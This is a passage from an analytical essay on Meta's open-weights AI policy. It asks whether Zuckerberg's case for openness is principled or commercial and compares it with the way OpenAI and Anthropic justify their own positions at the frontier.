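A model that was dangerous but worth little money would be a better test. Audiobox, an audio generator that people could use to imitate voices, comes close. Meta told the Commerce Department that it had withheld the model's weights, which suggests the exception for danger is real. The opposite test would be a profitable model that Meta had shown to be safe to publish, because if Meta kept that model closed, danger could not be the reason.

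Calculated strategy and motivated reasoning are even harder to distinguish using the record, because both lead to the same releases and differ only in what Zuckerberg privately believes. A developer who wants to know whether the next Muse will be open can ignore the difference, since Meta's interests are the better guide in either case.

### Can an interested party be right?

Even if Zuckerberg benefits from an argument, it may still be right. If he would have called for openness whether or not it made the world safer, his call for it is not evidence either way. A listener should judge the argument only by the reasons he gave.

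Bernoff's principle also applies to the companies that disagree with Meta. According to an August 2026 PBS discussion of the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic consider it too dangerous to release the strongest models openly. They also sell access to closed models, so caution serves their commercial interests just as openness served Meta's in 2024. Almost everyone in the industry has a commercial interest in the position they argue for, so that interest alone is not enough to dismiss an argument.

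Motive matters more when a claim rests on trust. Anyone can check whether access to weights helps researchers study a model, no matter who makes the claim. Outsiders cannot check Meta's reasons for closing Muse Wonder in the same way, because Meta holds the model and decides which tests to publish. Zuckerberg's promises about future releases also depend on trust, and his critics have the stronger argument there because Meta has already stopped publishing its best models once.

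### Why each laboratory says it should lead

Anthropic has long defended its place at the frontier on safety grounds. In the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, it argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. Zuckerberg's argument has the same form. In Meta's August essay, he wrote that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, and that "if those labs lead, then the balance of power will favor larger institutions", whereas it will favour individuals if Meta's principles lead. He had told investors in October 2025 that he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab", according to the transcript published by Meta (2025). Both companies therefore treat their own success as part of the route to a good outcome, which gives them a reason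 to keep racing.

Anthropic's argument is about the danger of careless developers, so a careful developer with a large lead can use it to slow down or withhold a model. Zuckerberg's is about the danger of concentrated power, which a large lead for Meta would itself create. He could reply that he wants Meta's principles to win, and that other companies are free to adopt them. But if Meta gets well ahead, by his argument it would have to share the lead, and keeping its most advanced models closed makes that harder.
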